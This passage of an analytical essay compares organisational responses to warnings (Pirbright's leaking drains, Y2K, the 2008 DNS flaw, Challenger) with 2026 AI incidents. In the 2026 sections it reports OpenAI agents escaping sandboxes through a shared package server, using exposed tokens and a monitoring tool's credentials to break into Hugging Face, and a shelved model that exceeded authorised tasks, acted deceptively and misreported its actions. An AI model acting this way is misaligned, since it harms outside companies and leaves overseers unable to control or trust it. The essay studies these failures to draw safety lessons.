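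Genetic analysis could not show which laboratory the virus had come from, because the farm virus differed from Merial's stock at five positions in its genetic code and from the institute's at six, too small a gap to settle the matter. Merial is the more likely source because of the quantities involved. HSE thought it likely that live virus had entered the drains from Merial, but found that the company had met its duty to treat its waste first (Farmers Weekly's *Foot and mouth disease outbreak reports published*, 2007). Merial had argued in August that it did not release water from the site, because it passed its treated water to the institute, which treated it again and released it (The Dairy Site's *Merial acknowledge the interim report issued by the HSE today*). That was true of the sewer, but it did not account for what had leaked from the pipes on the way.

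Investigators inferred the leak. HSE established that live virus could get into the drains and, in the words of its chief executive, "judged it likely" that the virus had then contaminated the soil (quoted in VetClick's *Leaky Drain Led To Foot And Mouth Outbreak*, 2007). Spratt had no clear evidence of virus in the waste or in the ground. This is not surprising, because the virus may survive only three days in summer soil and the investigators did not arrive until August.

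The other explanations were weaker. The wind blew from Pirbright towards the farm for about 14 hours on 23 July, while Merial was processing its second batch, but the virus would also have had to get through two filters in which HSE found no fault. Spratt could not rule out that a member of staff had carried the virus out. Staff at both laboratories understood the showering and quarantine rules well, but nobody seemed to check that they followed them. Spratt found no sign of sabotage, and he warned that the cause might never be established.

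### Four years of letters

Whether or not the pipes caused the outbreak, there had been warnings about them for years. Spratt found letters about replacing them, going back to 2003, between the institute, Merial, Defra and the BBSRC. The letters show disagreement about the cost, the specification and how much of the pipe was Merial's responsibility. The institute's biological safety officer, whose job was to prevent escapes, had spent four years trying to get someone to fund the work. The World Socialist Web Site (2007), a partisan outlet relaying a report by Channel 4 News, reports that Merial described the problems with the drains to Defra in July 2004. It also reports that the environment secretary, Hilary Benn, admitted there had been a long dispute between Merial and the institute over who should pay for repairs.

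Both the institute and Merial had reasons not to pay for repairing the pipes. The pipes ran across the institute's land, and the institute charged Merial for every cubic metre of waste it treated, so Merial could reasonably expect the drains to work. The institute could reply that its own small experiments hardly needed them, and that the danger came from a company producing virus on an industrial scale. The redevelopment gave everyone another reason to wait, since new pipes might soon be in the wrong place, but the new laboratories were not due to open until about 2012.

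Merial's site director thought it very likely that live virus entered the drains, and Defra's inspectors knew that it might. The safety officer did not know that Merial believed this, so when he asked for money to replace the old pipes, he also lacked his best argument, which was that the work would stop live virus from leaking into a field.

Defra had both pieces of information. On 2 August 2004, within weeks of Merial's letter about the drains, it wrote to Merial that the company's waste was potentially contaminated and needed proper containment until it reached the treatment plant. An official who read the two letters together would have had a specific warning three years before the outbreak, so the failure was foreseeable in the strong sense, at least for Defra.

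Nobody knew how bad the pipes were because nobody had regularly inspected them, which was itself a reason to do so. HSE finished its survey in about a month, and a survey in 2004 would have settled much of the argument about risk. The institute's large-animal building heated its waste to destroy the virus before releasing it. Merial could have done something similar without any digging, though it would have needed new equipment to treat about 20 cubic metres of waste a day.

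### How much new pipes were worth

Spratt's account of the dispute doesn't give a price for the pipes, but their value can be estimated. Farms around Pirbright had gone nearly 50 years without such an outbreak, so suppose the chance of an escape was 2% a year and new pipes would have removed it. The chance of at least one escape between 2003 and 2012 would then have been about 17%. If each escape cost only the £12.5 million offered to English farmers, new pipes would have been worth about £2 million.

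That figure is far too low because it leaves out lost exports, the cost of fighting the disease and the chance of a much worse outbreak. If one escape in a hundred turned into another epidemic like the one in 2001, the value of the pipes would rise by about £13 million. The percentages are guesses, but they show that most of the value lay in preventing a disaster that the people arguing over the bill had little reason to expect.

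Farmers and taxpayers would have paid for most of that disaster. Merial, which may have caused the leak, lost about six months of vaccine production in two stoppages. But the maximum fine for breaking a licence's terms was £5,000, too little to give anyone a reason to replace a drain. After the reports came out, farmers' leaders threatened to sue Defra (The Independent's *Government lab blamed for foot-and-mouth*).

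### A regulator with other interests

Defra licensed and inspected the site, paid for much of the institute's research and relied on the institute to diagnose the disease. Defra also bought vaccine from Merial. It was the institute's largest customer, accounting for about 65% of its work at Pirbright according to Spratt, and 43% of its expected income for 2007–08 according to Anderson.

Defra's inspections were not thorough. They did not include technical tests of the facilities, and Defra did not exchange reports with the agency that inspected Merial's vaccine production. In December 2006 Defra found conditions at the institute broadly satisfactory and then halved the number of reports it required. The official in charge told Anderson that he knew live virus was probably entering the drains but trusted the final treatment to kill it. Defra accepted this danger as a "tacit risk" without ever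 formally assessing it.

Sir Bill Callaghan (2007), who reviewed the regulation of animal viruses for the government, thought an independent regulator would have read Merial's letters about the drains and made sure the drains worked. Parliament's Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills Committee quoted him in its *Sixth Report* and concluded that the regulator's failings had apparently contributed to the outbreak. Defra disagreed. Its officials accepted that regulation could improve but said the site's managers were responsible for containing the virus.

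Defra was right about the managers' legal duty, but the managers had failed to agree and Defra had the power to enforce that duty. It is less clear whether Defra's conflict of interest explains its inaction. Spratt wrote only that people could perceive a conflict, and Anderson blamed the whole system, describing the official as doing his best with limited resources. Still, Defra had two disincentives to enforce the duty that an independent regulator would not have had. Its one strong power was to suspend a licence, which would have closed a laboratory or a vaccine supplier that it needed. Its research contracts also had to cover a share of the institute's upkeep, so stricter standards could have left it with less money for research.

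### The repairs and the second leak

Merial stopped production on 4 August 2007. Benn made better drains a condition of restarting, and he renewed the company's licence on 6 November. The threat of keeping the factory closed got the drains improved within three months, after years of letters had failed to do so.

Thirteen days later a faulty valve at Merial released live virus into the drains again. This time the improved drains contained it. But the institute, which was Merial's landlord, said it had not known that Merial was producing vaccine again, although the new licence required the two to agree on how they would share information. Defra suspended the licence until February 2008.

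The government accepted all of HSE's and Spratt's recommendations (The Cattle Site's *Publication Of Reports Into Foot And Mouth Outbreak In Surrey* (2007)), and HSE took over inspection and enforcement after Callaghan's review. In December 2014 the research institute, now called the Pirbright Institute, accepted every recommendation of another safety review, commissioned by its own trustees (Pirbright Institute 2014). But in a separate case HSE prosecuted the institute for breaching its licence, and a court fined it £22,000. The institute pleaded guilty and said that it had reported the breaches itself and that no virus had escaped. The prosecution suggests that HSE was willing to act as inspector, though it brought the case as Defra's agent.

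### Drains and sandboxes

AI sandboxes that look separate can fail in a similar way if they share a connection. OpenAI's sandboxes were all connected to one package server, much as both laboratories emptied into the same pipe. Engineers can check every sandbox or laboratory in such a system and find nothing wrong, because the fault is in a shared component that nobody fully controls.

The comparison is weaker when it comes to what is being contained, because a virus does not search for a gap. Spratt thought the pipes had probably leaked for months or years without infecting a farm, and the outbreak seems to have also needed rain, building work and passing lorries. An AI agent that is stuck on its task may search, so it can find in hours a gap that a virus might never get through. A sandbox's long record without an escape is therefore weaker evidence of safety if the agents inside it have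 become more capable or more persistent.

Repairs also last longer against a virus than against an AI agent. Once the pipes at Pirbright were sound, the virus could not search for another way out, whereas OpenAI's agents found a new way through the package server within a day of its return to use. Engineers can measure how much virus a disinfectant destroys and expect roughly the same result next year, but a sandbox tested with an older model may not contain a newer one.

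The virus is in one respect harder to stop than an escaped AI agent, because it multiplies in every animal it infects and nobody can switch it off. The operator can usually still stop an escaped agent if someone notices the escape.

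## Warnings that were acted on

Four organisations argued for years over the drains at Pirbright. In the late 1990s, by contrast, governments and companies in more than 170 countries worked to fix the Year 2000 date flaw in their computers before the immovable deadline of 1 January 2000. Without cases like this, where people acted in time, it would be hard to tell whether the weaknesses at Pirbright or OpenAI explain what went wrong there or exist in every large organisation.

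### The year-2000 problem

Computer memory was so expensive in the 1950s and 1960s that programmers stored only the last two digits of a year. They expected newer systems to replace their programs long before 2000, according to *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, a report by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. Subtracting two-digit years gives the wrong age when the dates fall in different centuries. Thomas (2017), a computer scientist who worked on the problem at Deloitte, gives the example of a woman born in 1888 whose age was calculated in 1992 as 4 instead of 104, because 92 minus 88 is 4. From 1 January 2000, programs that handled pay, pensions and loans could make similar mistakes by reading "00" as 1900.

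The Y2K warning was specific and came years ahead. Australia's Treasury pointed out at the time that Y2K, unlike most economic disturbances, had a precisely known date (*Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*, The Canberra Times). Thomas wrote in the Gulf Times that the New York Stock Exchange had finished a seven-year, $30 million repair by 1995. But a British government survey that year found that only 15% of senior managers were fully aware of the problem and only 8% of companies had assessed their own risk.

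Outside pressure then made the year 2000 flaw a matter for company directors. From 1997 most audit firms required their clients to deal with it. Thomas's *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017) describes auditors wondering whether they could approve the accounts of companies that might collapse. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, reminded listed companies that fraud laws covered their statements about the year 2000. It also took action against brokers who failed to report how ready they were. The Senate committee sent hundreds of letters to companies and public bodies. Its final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), says it was crucial that responsibility moved from technicians to top managers.

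Fear of lawsuits can make companies repair a flaw, but it can also keep them quiet about it, because an admission may help a customer sue. Congress passed two laws to reduce this problem. The first, in October 1998, limited the liability of companies that shared information in good faith and eased the fear that competitors who did so would break antitrust law. The second, in July 1999, discouraged frivolous lawsuits and encouraged companies to settle problems out of court. A company that did nothing still took a serious legal risk. According to *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005), anyone who sued such a company after a breakdown would almost certainly have won.

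The US Commerce Department estimated American spending at about $100 billion. The research company IDC later put it at $134 billion, plus $13 billion for minor repairs in 2000 and 2001, according to Fox Business' *Y2K*. The highest worldwide estimate, $500 billion, came from a Newsweek journalist. Some of this money bought equipment that companies would have needed soon anyway.

### What still failed

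Some faults remained after the repairs. A ground station for American intelligence satellites failed, $50 million in Medicare payments arrived a day late, and 800 slot machines in Delaware shut down. The Navajo Nation's police lost seven of their eight dispatch servers and worked by hand until 19 January. A court system in Bari, Italy, erased its data for 1999. The Senate committee collected these reports from sources it thought reliable, though it could not verify each one, and it found no serious disruption anywhere.

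Many more faults probably stayed secret, because organisations had no reason to announce faults they had quietly repaired. Australia, Germany and 30 other countries reported no incidents to the official international website, although reliable news services had found some in many of these countries. In surveys before the new year, more than 70% of companies said they had already had date faults, nearly all of them unknown to the public. These faults show that the flaw was real, and that companies could often fix it after something had gone wrong, without customers noticing.

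### Whether the money was wasted

Quiggin, an Australian economist, concluded that most of the money spent specifically on the Y2K problem was wasted. His main evidence is that countries that did little also had few problems. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and Italians repaired only critical systems. A British campaign group, Taskforce 2000, advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year, but nothing serious happened in either. Small businesses and schools that had not prepared were also fine. Quiggin thinks most organisations should have repaired their few critical systems and fixed the rest only if they failed.

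He also argues that people could have known this by mid-1999. The consultancy Gartner had predicted that 35% of failures would occur during 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Since nobody had reported a failure of a critical system in 1999, his best estimate for 2000 was zero. This is too confident, because if the true expected number for 2000 had been three, the chance of seeing none in 1999 would still have been about one in five.

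The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which the United Nations and the World Bank had set up, replied that countries spent roughly in proportion to their dependence on computers. But its own index, which adjusts spending for the number of automated systems in each country, ranged from $2 in Bulgaria to $318 in Sweden, so something other than dependence on computers must explain the 159-fold difference.

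Part of the explanation is that countries that started late could do the same work for less. In 1996 repairs cost an estimated $1 to $2 per line of program code, and experts expected the price to pass $4 by 1998, but automatic tools brought it down to a few cents. Late starters also knew which machines to ignore. Experts had predicted that 2% to 3% of embedded chips, the small processors inside equipment such as lifts and pumps, would fail, but tests in late 1999 suggested 0.001%. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* notes that software makers had also sent corrected programs around the world, so some customers were safe without having prepared. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) adds that people in poorer countries relied less on computers and had more practice at coping with breakdowns.

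Quiggin answers that Italy had many computers, and that if waiting for others to do the work was safe, Australia should have waited too. He may be right about Australia, but not every country could have waited, because somebody had to write the repair tools and test the lifts first.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Quiggin accepts that vigorous repair of critical systems was justified. The committee thought the spending was justified, but it relied on evidence from 1998 and early 1999, before the tests showed how few chips would fail. Repairing old financial programs was probably worthwhile, while much of the work on chips and small offices probably was not. Nobody knows how much of the money went to each. Australia's national effort cost an estimated A$12 billion, but the official report on it was 17 pages long and did not analyze costs and benefits.

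### Why prevention looks unnecessary afterwards

Nothing happens if people remove a danger completely, or if the danger was imaginary. In a country that had repaired its computers, a quiet New Year in 2000 was therefore equally likely either way, and should not have changed anyone's mind about whether the danger had been real.

Quiggin was right to look at countries that had done little to prepare, because they provide better evidence of whether the danger was exaggerated. Suppose, with invented figures, that an unprepared country had a 30% chance of serious disruption. Ten such countries would all escape disruption only about 3% of the time, so their escape would be strong evidence of exaggeration. But if imported repairs had already cut each country's chance of disruption to 5%, all ten would escape 60% of the time. Much of the argument about Italy is therefore about how unprepared it was.

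A precaution can be right even if it turns out to have been unnecessary. If it removes a 10% chance of disaster, then nine times in ten the disaster would not have happened anyway. Hindsight bias then makes the safe outcome seem obvious, just as it does with disasters.

Officials who prepared for 2000 soon met this reaction. The Cooperation Center reported that second-guessing by outsiders had become the main issue for national coordinators. They could have answered it best with records of what would have failed without repairs. In Charlotte, North Carolina, for example, the emergency telephone system broke down during a year-2000 test on 29 December 1999. One failed test like that is better evidence of the danger than the lack of failures in places that had made repairs.

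Managers prepared for Y2K, although they could expect little thanks, because they risked more blame for waiting than for acting. Quiggin notes that someone who advised waiting would gain little by being right and risked blame for any breakdown, while someone who advised a full repair could credit it for the lack of trouble. Before WannaCry, hospital managers deciding whether to install a patch risked more blame for installing it than for waiting.

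### The flaw in the internet's naming system, 2008

In early 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a way to attack the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates website names into the numerical addresses computers use. A customer who typed her bank's correct address could have ended up on a criminal's copy of the site. A message on an ICANN mailing list, *Massive, Coordinated Patch To the DNS Released*, warned that an attacker could replace every site an internet provider's customers tried to visit.

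A name server that does not know an address asks another server and stores the answer. It attaches one of only 65,536 possible numbers to each question and rejects any reply with the wrong number. Researchers already knew that an attacker could guess the number and send a false reply, but an attacker who failed usually had to wait for the stored answer to expire before trying again. Kaminsky avoided the wait by asking about one random name after another and putting the false address for his real target in an extra part of each false reply.

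Faber (2008), in *Responsible Disclosure*, a case study from the security centre CERT, calls the DNS attack a new technique more than a vulnerability. Microsoft had used a similar distinction to defend its inaction on Harris's discovery, but the DNS suppliers issued a patch without first settling what to call the problem. The patch made the server send each question from a randomly chosen port, one of about 16,000 numbered channels. An attacker then had to guess the port as well, which raised the number of combinations to about a billion. At 1,000 guesses a second (an invented rate), a successful attack would take about 12 days on average instead of about a minute. Faber calls the patch an interim fix because it only made the attack harder.

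Kaminsky and a small group of specialists met at Microsoft on 31 March and agreed on a plan. CERT then contacted about 150 suppliers, at first without giving details. On 8 July, 14 weeks after the meeting, the suppliers released their patches together. Kaminsky announced the flaw that day but planned to withhold the technical details for another 30 days, so that operators could install the patches before attackers knew how to exploit the flaw.

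CircleID's *Day 30* reported that the details came out after 13 days. In *The DNS Vulnerability*, Schneier thought that too many people had known the secret for it to last, and that others were clever enough to work it out. Attack code was public two days after the details came out. *Researcher Urges Prompt Patch to Fix DNS Flaw* (Prince, 2008) reported that Kaminsky again urged operators to patch. In *Lesson From the DNS Bug* (2008), Schneier described those who had not patched as scrambling to catch up. By 30 July, CERT had confirmed real attacks.

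Faber measured how fast people had patched. In one group of servers, 62% were vulnerable at the start. That share fell by about 10 percentage points in the first week and 8 points in each later week, then levelled off at about 25% after a month. At that rate, about 45% were still vulnerable on the day of the leak. If the secret had lasted for the planned month, another 20% or so of the servers would have been patched before it came out, but about 25% would still have been exposed.

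Jackson (2008) reported in *DNS May Be Patched, but Danger Still Lurks* that Kaminsky, speaking at the Black Hat conference in August, praised the "remarkable amount of uptake". Faber was less impressed by the speed but also judged that the method had worked. The long secret preparation had added little risk, and most operators had patched within a month. Suppliers today could not count on so much time. Attackers took two days to publish working code in 2008, but attacks on the PHP flaws of 2026 began within an hour.

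### AI models held back in 2026

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only a limited release in spring 2026, around the time AISI found an unusually large jump in the model's hacking ability. A restriction like this gives defenders time only until open-weight models catch up.

OpenAI's best-known restrictions came after its agents broke into Hugging Face. In August it said it had paused some training for two weeks, according to Fortune. In September it launched GPT-6 Astra but, Axios reported, limited the most powerful hacking tools to a small group of testers. Later that month it temporarily halted the training of some of its most advanced models after further security concerns, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*.

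On 28 September OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had gone beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), it had also behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, and in some tests it did not accurately report its own actions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

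OpenAI gave up a planned product a day before its annual developers' conference, which is better evidence of caution than a statement of principle. But the company still had new products to sell, because it had released two other GPT-6 models the week before and said that more were coming. It was also under intense public scrutiny. Outsiders cannot tell how far below the standard the model fell, or whether OpenAI would have made the same decision before July.

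Withholding a model from customers also does nothing to contain it during testing. Jain said OpenAI wants its development to be safe inside the company too, but has an "extremely high bar" when it ships a model to users. The July break-in happened where the standard was, by her description, less strict. The pauses in training dealt with that danger more directly, but they came after the harm. One company's restraint cannot stop people from misusing other companies' models, as most of the ARTEX attackers did.

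### The banks' response

American banks first restricted AI agents from outside the bank. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* reported that by October, several large banks were blocking these agents from customers' accounts. Citigroup still allowed approved services to read account data, and the brokerage Charles Schwab was developing a connection that could read balances but not move money. Besides safety, the banks may have had a commercial motive. Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools* notes that agents could move customers' idle cash to competitors that pay more interest.

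In November the banks were also restricting agents they had built themselves. According to unnamed sources in Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026), several banks had set up teams after the Hugging Face break-in to look for similar weaknesses in their own systems. Banks then limited how long agents could work and what they could access, put passwords and activity records out of the agents' reach, and kept test environments separate from daily operations. They were also reviewing ways to disconnect a faulty agent and testing backup procedures, since disconnecting one could interrupt work such as loan processing or fraud detection.

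No bank had suffered such an incident by December 2026. This is weak evidence that the new controls work, because they were at most about five months old and the banks had already had some of them before. But the controls fit the known failure well, since OpenAI's agents had used shared credentials, worked for unusually long periods and, on 19 July, taken a monitoring tool's credentials. According to one source, the incident also made banks slower to adopt the newest models, which is one drawback of the precaution.

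Whether decisions like these count as prevention depends on whose harm one considers.

| Decision in 2026 | Harm that had already happened | Harm it could still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Limited release of Mythos Preview | Hackers' misuse of an earlier Claude model | Misuse of the new model |
| OpenAI's pauses in training | Break-ins by OpenAI's agents | More escapes during training |
| Limits on GPT-6 Astra's hacking tools | Break-ins by other OpenAI models | Misuse by customers |
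| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Break-ins by other OpenAI models | Unauthorised actions while working for customers |
| Banks' limits on their own agents | Break-ins at other companies | A first incident at a bank |

Only the Mythos Preview decision came before the July break-in. As one would hope, the banks treated another company's failure as a specific warning about their own systems.

### What the successes have in common

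In all these cases, the people who had to act could examine evidence of the danger before it harmed them. Technicians could test for the year-2000 problem. Kaminsky explained his attack to the suppliers because, as Schneier notes, companies like Microsoft and Cisco would not have believed him otherwise. OpenAI had its own test results for GPT-6.1 Astra, and the banks could study what had happened at Hugging Face.

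The organisations that acted also had a remedy that let them carry on with most of their work. Companies kept their computers and corrected the dates, and the banks kept their agents but gave them less access. It is much harder for an organisation to accept a precaution that requires it to give up its main business, and these cases don't show whether any would do so.

Most of the decision-makers had something to lose by waiting. Company directors faced auditors and lawsuits, and a bank would be harmed directly if one of its agents moved money or damaged records. The DNS suppliers fit this pattern less well, because much of the harm would have fallen on internet users. But their patch was quick to design, and they could share the embarrassment by releasing it together.

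Having a date also helped. Nobody could postpone 1 January 2000, and 150 competing suppliers shared the target of 8 July 2008. A planned product launch can work in a similar way because somebody has to approve it and can refuse, whereas a test that is already running, like OpenAI's on 27 June, continues unless somebody stops it.

Another advantage in the older cases was that outsiders could check the work. Auditors asked companies for evidence, and within days of the DNS announcement any operator could use a free online tool to see whether a server was still vulnerable. The AI companies and the banks mostly checked their own work. Even with free tools and worldwide publicity, about a quarter of the servers in Faber's group were still unpatched after a month.

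## Why the warnings failed: the cases compared

In most of the eight cases, someone gave a specific warning while there was still time for a remedy. The table lists the main warnings, who would have borne the burden of acting on them, and where the response stopped.

| Case | Who warned | Specific? | Lead time | Remedy | Who would have paid | Who suffered | Where the response stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
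| OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026 | An internal team, a monitoring tool, employees | Yes | 46 days (26 May to 11 July) | Restricting the package server | OpenAI | Hugging Face and other companies | Before any decision in May and June; at the decision, for the emails |
| Tests at other laboratories, 2026 | Nobody at Irregular; AISI's own findings and OpenAI's announcement | No; partly | None; 4 days | Checking the connection; postponing the test | Testers and AI developers | Outside companies | Noticing; deciding |
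| Prompt injection | Security researchers | Yes, for some products | Over 3 years in general; 8 days for Cline | Partial: fewer permissions | Developers, and users of less capable agents | Users | Deciding; at Cline, checking the repair |
| AI-assisted hacking | 26 researchers in 2018 | No | About 7 years | Partial: safeguards, faster patching | Developers, software makers, operators | Organisations under attack and their customers | Deciding, with nobody in charge |
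| WannaCry, 2017 | Microsoft and NHS Digital | Yes | 59 days from the patch | Patch or firewall settings | Hospital trusts | Patients and trusts | Carrying out and checking |
| Microsoft's login software, 2020 | Andrew Harris, then CyberArk | Yes | At least 13 months | Switching off a feature | Microsoft, and customers through extra logins | Customers | Deciding |
| Pirbright, 2007 | The safety officer and Merial | Yes, once combined | 3 years | Surveying and replacing pipes | The institute, Merial or public funders | Mostly farmers | Passing on and deciding |
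| Year 2000 and DNS flaws | Programmers and auditors; Dan Kaminsky | Yes | Years; 14 weeks | Correcting dates; a patch | Companies and governments; suppliers and operators | Few people | It mostly did not stop |

At OpenAI, the NHS, Microsoft, Pirbright and Cline, the warning left more than enough time for the remedy, so an earlier one might have changed little. The people who would have paid for the remedy were also seldom the ones who suffered most. Eight selected cases are not enough to tell how common these patterns are, though a single clear exception is enough to show that an explanation doesn't cover every case.

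### Signals and noise

In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), Roberta Wohlstetter argued that American officials had plenty of evidence of a coming attack but could not pick it out from a mass of irrelevant and misleading reports. She called the useful evidence "signals" and the rest "noise".

Noise is a good explanation for why the break-ins during Irregular's tests, hidden among more than 140,000 records, took so long to discover. It may also partly explain why Microsoft's overloaded response centre dismissed Harris's report. But it can't explain failures that came after someone had noticed the problem, as at Pirbright, where several organisations wrote to each other about the same drains for four years. People can also respond well despite noise. The State Department's security staff had seen false alarms from their email rule, but they still investigated the alerts that exposed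 the 2023 intrusion.

Noise is a better excuse for inaction when fewer warnings are right, but no study seems to measure how often warnings inside organisations prove right. *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, a paper that draws on work for NASA, offers a method for choosing how strong a signal should be before it triggers a warning, but it does not report how often such warnings are right.

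Two of the 39 alerts that NHS Digital issued between March and May 2017, or about 5%, concerned the flaw WannaCry used. Suppose that acting on all 39 would have prevented the whole £92 million loss, and that the other 37 were worthless. On this rough estimate, the NHS would have broken even by spending £2.4 million on each alert, or about £10,000 per trust. That would have paid for at least a few weeks of a technician's time, so an alert was worth acting on even if it had only a 5% chance of being useful.

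### Dangers that build up unnoticed

The British sociologist Barry Turner studied official inquiries into accidents for his book *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). He found that a disaster typically followed a long "incubation period", during which events contradicted what people believed about a hazard but nobody noticed them or put them together. He also described how a visible problem can act as a decoy, absorbing people's attention while a more dangerous one develops.

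This fits the OpenAI case closely, and there were other early signs besides the message board. On 13 May, an agent looking for a missing file searched Hugging Face with a login token that someone had left exposed online. On 26 May, other agents used six such tokens to set up a repository on Hugging Face's website, and one agent built a relay there for reaching other sites. OpenAI found no evidence connecting this activity with the July intrusion, but both involved Hugging Face and the same kind of stolen access.

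The server's failure on 4 July then drew attention away from the agents' messages. Engineers repaired the server, and the leaders in charge did not learn about the messages. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company at first understood even the break-in "primarily as a security issue". It concluded only later that the models had turned to unintended strategies because their tasks were hard. A company that sees only a security problem will fix the server and may not think to change how it trains the models.

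Turner's account also fits Pirbright, where the safety officer knew that the pipes were old and Merial knew that live virus was probably entering them. Bringing scattered information together would have helped both Pirbright and OpenAI. The account does not fit Microsoft's decision about its login software, because Harris had already explained the danger to the product managers responsible.

### The Challenger launch decision

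People can also get used to a problem they see repeatedly. Diane Vaughan developed this idea, which she called the normalization of deviance, from her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the booster rockets. The joint's rubber seals, called O-rings, stiffen in the cold and seal less well. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had warned his managers in writing six months earlier that a failed seal could kill the crew.

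On the night before the launch, staff from NASA and Morton Thiokol held a three-hour teleconference about the cold. The forecast was 31°F (about −1°C), and the coldest previous launch had been at 53°F (12°C). Thiokol's engineers advised waiting for warmer weather. NASA officials challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers then overruled the engineers and approved the launch.

The evidence looked weaker than it was. *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, 1989) explains that the discussion relied on a chart of only the seven launches on which heat had damaged an O-ring. These launches took place at 53°F to 75°F and showed no obvious trend. The chart omitted the 16 launches without damage because people thought they contained no information about the effect of temperature.

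The 16 undamaged launches, which contained most of the information, had all taken place at 66°F or above. Across all 23 launches, heat had damaged O-rings on all four below 65°F but on only three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest launches would all be among the seven with damage would have been about 0.4%. Choosing 65°F as the dividing line after seeing the data exaggerates this result a little, but the pattern is still strong.

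Dalal and colleagues fitted a standard statistical model to all 23 launches. It relates the temperature *t*, in degrees Fahrenheit, to the probability *p* that heat will damage any one of the boosters' six main O-rings:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = 5.085 − 0.1156*t*

This gives an 82% probability of damage at 31°F and 14% at 60°F. Damage did not always lead to disaster, because each joint had a backup ring. After allowing for this, Dalal and colleagues estimated that waiting for a 60°F day would have reduced the chance of a catastrophic failure from at least 13% at 31°F to about 2%.

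These estimates are uncertain because no shuttle had launched at a temperature within 20 degrees of the forecast. The statisticians also knew the outcome, although they used only data that existed before the launch. Still, the engineers could have drawn the full chart that evening. Nobody asked for such an analysis, perhaps partly because NASA distrusted the method. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) argues that NASA's resistance to calculating probabilities contributed to the accident, and quotes the agency's former head of reliability, Will Willoughby, as saying "Statistics don't count for anything."

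Vaughan's book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) concentrates on the years before the teleconference. The engineers had originally expected no heat damage to the O-rings. When they found some, they studied it, concluded that the joint had enough margin, and let the shuttle fly again. Each safe return made the next case of damage seem more normal. Vaughan thought managers had mostly followed NASA's procedures, under which the damage had come to count as an acceptable risk, and she rejected the common view that they had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives.

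Among the eight cases, Defra's handling of Pirbright is the closest match. A Defra official knew that live virus was probably entering the drains and accepted the risk. AISI similarly decided to keep internet access open for stronger models after it had caused no trouble with weaker ones. OpenAI's staff may also have got used to agents that hacked and misused the package server, but the company has not published their reasoning. Irregular is an exception because its engineers did not know the connection was open, so they could not have got used to it.

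A single disaster may not end the habit. Boisjoly complained in *NASA, Morton Thiokol Must Rethink Risk* that, after the Challenger accident, the two organisations had done too little to change how they judged risk.

### Costs that fall on others

*Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), by the computer scientist Ross Anderson, argues that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology. His best example is cash machine fraud. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank was wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud even though they spent less on security, because they had a reason to spend the money well.

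Anderson also used an example from the economist Hal Varian. A computer owner might pay $100 for software that protects her own machine, but would hardly pay $1 to stop criminals from using that machine to attack Amazon. Anderson's general rule is to expect problems when the party able to protect a system is not the party that suffers if it fails.

The rule fits the OpenAI, Irregular, Cline, Microsoft and Pirbright cases well. It is easier to test than an explanation based on people's attitudes, because we can often work out who would have suffered from a failure without knowing what anyone was thinking. In *Security Economics*, a later account of the field he helped to found, Anderson writes that this kind of research has begun to influence government policy.

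But incentives do not explain every case. NHS trusts suffered much of the harm from WannaCry themselves, yet many had not patched their systems. NASA also suffered from its own failure, losing a shuttle, its crew and much of its reputation. The suppliers that fixed the DNS flaw acted quickly even though internet users would have suffered most of the harm. Organisations may misjudge a danger to themselves, and they sometimes protect others because the remedy is cheap or they care about their reputation.

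### Problems that people know about and postpone

Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins's 2004 book *Predictable Surprises* describes disasters that take leaders by surprise even though they knew about the problem and knew it was getting worse. The leaders wait because fixing the problem would cost money now, while the benefit is uncertain and comes later, and because some people gain from leaving things as they are.

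Pirbright's drains have almost all of these features. Suppose again that the chance of an escape was 2% a year. A manager who expected to spend three years in the job had a 94% chance of leaving before anything happened. Postponing the repair would probably work out well for that manager, but if every successor reasoned the same way, an escape within 35 years would be more likely than not. Windows XP in hospitals and Microsoft's 2016 signing key are similar, because their owners had planned replacements and fallen behind.

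OpenAI's failure in June was different because the on-call staff had to quickly judge an unfamiliar event, and the leaders did not know enough to postpone anything deliberately. The reported emails are a better example of deliberate postponement, because executives answered a known concern by saying that the tests had to continue.

The year-2000 flaw is the most useful comparison. It was also an old, worsening problem that was expensive to fix, and nobody would notice the benefit of fixing it. Organisations still repaired it because they could not move the date and their directors feared auditors and lawsuits. The features that Bazerman and Watkins list therefore make delay tempting but not inevitable.

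### Accidents that nobody could single out

The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he argued that some technologies are so complex that small faults combine in ways nobody can foresee, and so tightly linked that the trouble spreads before people can intervene. Accidents are then a normal result of the system, even if everyone does their job properly. More safety devices may not help, because they add parts that can interact.

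OpenAI's package server is an example of this last problem. The company introduced it partly as a safety measure, so that agents would not have to contact public software sites directly. The agents used it first as a meeting place and then as a way out. In the 2023 breach of Microsoft's email service, an old key and an unrelated flaw in how the service checked tokens were much more dangerous together than separately.

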